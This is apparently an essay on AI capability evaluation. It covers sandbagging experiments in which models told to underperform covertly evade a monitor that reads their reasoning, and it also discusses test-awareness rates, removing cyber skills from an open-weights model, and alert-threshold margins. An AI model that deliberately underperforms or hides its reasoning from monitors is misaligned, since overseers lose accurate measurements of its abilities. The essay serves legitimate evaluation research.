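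There are good reasons not to rely too much on this method. Taylor and colleagues warn that their models may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. The method also needs a correct example from the same test, since examples from other tests didn't work. The second team got its examples from a stronger model. When the model being tested is the strongest in the world, human experts would have to write the examples, and for some dangerous tasks perhaps no expert could.

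For Astra, OpenAI used instructions instead of training. When it told Astra and Sol to do badly on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, enough to move a model from above an 80% threshold to below it. OpenAI then told the models to avoid detection as well. A monitor that read their written reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly.

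These results show what Astra can do when instructed, but not what it is inclined to do. When OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra did not try to hide that it was underperforming on the questions. The results still weaken evaluators' earlier assurance that they could tell whether a model was trying by reading its reasoning. A dishonest employee who wanted a low score could also add an instruction to the prompt, and an outsider who saw only the answers, or even the reasoning, might not notice.

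### Awareness of testing

To hold back only on tests, a model would need to recognise them. OpenAI searched Astra's reasoning on about 54,000 simulated programming tasks and found signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the real conversations OpenAI had used to build the tasks.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested much more often in scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage. It did so in 41% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

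These figures come from tests of behaviour, and awareness of being tested probably does less harm to tests of ability. A model that behaves well only when watched can invalidate a behaviour test, but awareness would lower a capability score only if the model also had a reason to fail. The true rates of awareness may be higher than these figures, though, because evaluators can count only the suspicions that a model writes down, and Astra tends to write less of its reasoning than Sol did.

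When OpenAI left out every task on which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misbehaviour flags than Sol, so awareness of being tested didn't seem to explain the improvement. Evaluators could run the same check on capability scores. A model that did much worse in the runs where it mentioned a test would deserve a closer look.

### Hiding an ability and removing it

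A low score can also reflect a real lack of capability. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights anyone can download. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding skills. Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

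Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's own test of how well its models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain over K3. Much of the remaining gain may have come from better general programming, which Moonshot had deliberately kept.

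Moonshot's approach differs from refusal and sandbagging, which leave the ability in place for anyone who finds a way to bring it out. A model that never practised an attack has less ability to bring out. But we can't tell from the two scores how thoroughly the cuts worked. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much further training, so whatever K3 had already learned about hacking may still be there. Taylor and colleagues also note that a shallow attempt to make a model forget something can accidentally produce a sandbagging model.

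Evaluators can check whether a developer removed an ability or only hid it by trying to restore it. If a few examples bring the score back to 90%, the developer mostly hid it. If recovery takes training on a large dataset with a lot of computing, the developer removed some of the ability and should get credit for that in a threshold test. With open weights, a well-funded group could still do that training. The 81% therefore describes what an ordinary user gets, and the 90.5% may be closer to what such a group could reach.

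### Working out a safety margin

Even a perfect score is out of date by the next test. Google's alert thresholds allow for this by sitting below the critical level, and the size of the gap follows from two numbers. If ability doubles every $D$ months and tests take place every $T$ months, ability grows by a factor of $2^{T/D}$ between tests. The alert threshold therefore has to satisfy

$$\text{alert threshold} \le \frac{\text{critical level}}{2^{T/D}}$$

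METR reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of $2^{6/3.6}$, or about 3.2, between tests held six months apart. Suppose the critical level is a time horizon of 100 hours. If a developer's best model is at 31 hours in January, its best model in July should be at about 98 hours, just under the critical level. If the January model is at 40 hours, the best model in July should be at about 127 hours, and the developer will have been over the critical level for about five weeks before the July test. An alert threshold of 31 hours would have caught the second case in January.

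The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the doubling time. AISI's concern cyberattack and METR's mostly concern software work.

| Doubling time | Source | Growth in six months | Highest alert threshold, tests every six months | Highest alert threshold, tests every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 1.7-fold | 59% of critical | 77% of critical |
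| 4.7 months | AISI, 2026 | 2.4-fold | 41% | 64% |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 3.2-fold | 31% | 56% |
| 2.9 months | METR, June 2026 | 4.2-fold | 24% | 49% |

The doubling time is uncertain. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI cut its estimate roughly in half within months. A developer relying on the old figure would have set its alert threshold at 59 hours, and at the newer rate a model just below that would have reached about 143 hours by the next test. Two models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then rose well above even the faster trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a still faster trend. The estimate also depends on the token budget. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

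None of this accounts for weak elicitation. If a developer tests with 2.5 million tokens and an attacker can use 50 million, AISI's figures suggest that the attacker would get a time horizon about seven times as long. Dividing 31 hours by seven gives an alert threshold of about 4.5 hours, less than a twentieth of the critical level.

Google accepts in its framework that outsiders may put much more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do, and that this calls for conservative tests. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. That seems reasonable for a company whose researchers use its models every day.

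### The cost of a wide margin

A threshold of 4.5 hours would cause many false alarms. At METR's doubling rate, a developer's models would cross it about 16 months before they reached 100 hours. If the developer's elicitation had been good all along, about ten of those months would be unnecessary.

How much this matters depends on what the alert triggers. Sixteen months of closer assessments would be tedious but manageable, while delaying releases for that long would keep useful models from people who need them, including defenders. Moonshot argues, for instance, that open models help organisations find flaws in old software that nobody else is checking. A long run of false alarms would also make it seem sensible for Google to raise an alert threshold after a model reached it, as its framework allows in some cases. Anthropic has already dropped its main promise, so there is reason to worry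 that developers will abandon a rule they find too cautious.

This objection is much stronger against the allowance for weak elicitation than against the allowance for time between tests. Models will keep improving between January and July however well the developer tests them in January. But the sevenfold allowance for weak elicitation covers performance that the developer could measure by spending more on the test. If it ran its tests with 50 million tokens, it could justify an alert threshold much closer to 31 hours and avoid up to ten months of false alarms. Requiring a wider margin for weak tests therefore gives the developer a commercial reason to look for its model's best performance, which the threshold alone doesn't.
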